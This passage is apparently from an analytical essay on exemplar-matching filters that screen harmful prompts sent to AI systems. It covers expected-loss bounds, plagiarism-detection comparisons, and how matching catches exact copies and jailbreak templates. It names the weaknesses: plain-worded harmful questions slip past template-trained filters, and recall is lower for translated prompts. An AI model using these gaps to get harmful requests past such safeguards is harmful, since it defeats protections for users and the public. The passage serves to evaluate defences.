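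A low average error is less reassuring when some users are determined to get past the filter. Suppose a share α of uses comes from such people, who succeed with probability σ and then cause a loss of at least λ. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If α is one in 100,000, σ is 10% and λ is $10 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however well the filter handles everyone else.

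Ordinary misses are a more pressing problem for exemplar matching than any of these theorems. At a strict threshold, Alanova and colleagues' filter missed nearly all the harmful prompts in their most varied benchmark, and none of those prompts used a time-lock puzzle.

### What matching does cover

An exact copy of a stored example meets any similarity threshold. Amer and colleagues confirm that software can enforce a list of banned phrasings without error. Plagiarism detectors also perform best on exact copies. In PAN's 2011 competition, eight of nine detectors recovered at least 70% of the verbatim plagiarism. Once an operator has stored a harmful request, the filter will block anyone who resends it unchanged, but it may also refuse someone who pastes it in to ask what it means.

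Matching also works well against jailbreak templates, which people copy from each other and fill in with their own questions. In the simple model, if nine of a prompt's points come from the template and one comes from the question, two prompts with the same template but different questions have a similarity of 0.9. A single exemplar can then cover the template whatever the question, which probably explains why Alanova and colleagues' filter did so well on the benchmark full of templates. If 1,000 people use a template and the operator stores it after the fiftieth, the filter could catch as many as 950 of them. But because most of the score comes from the template, the filter may let the same harmful question through when someone asks it in plain words, and it may refuse a harmless question inside the template.

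Matching against examples can usually also catch light rewording of a stored request, as API7 found with near paraphrases. It can usually catch template-based prompts that have been machine-translated into languages with plenty of written text, though with somewhat lower recall.
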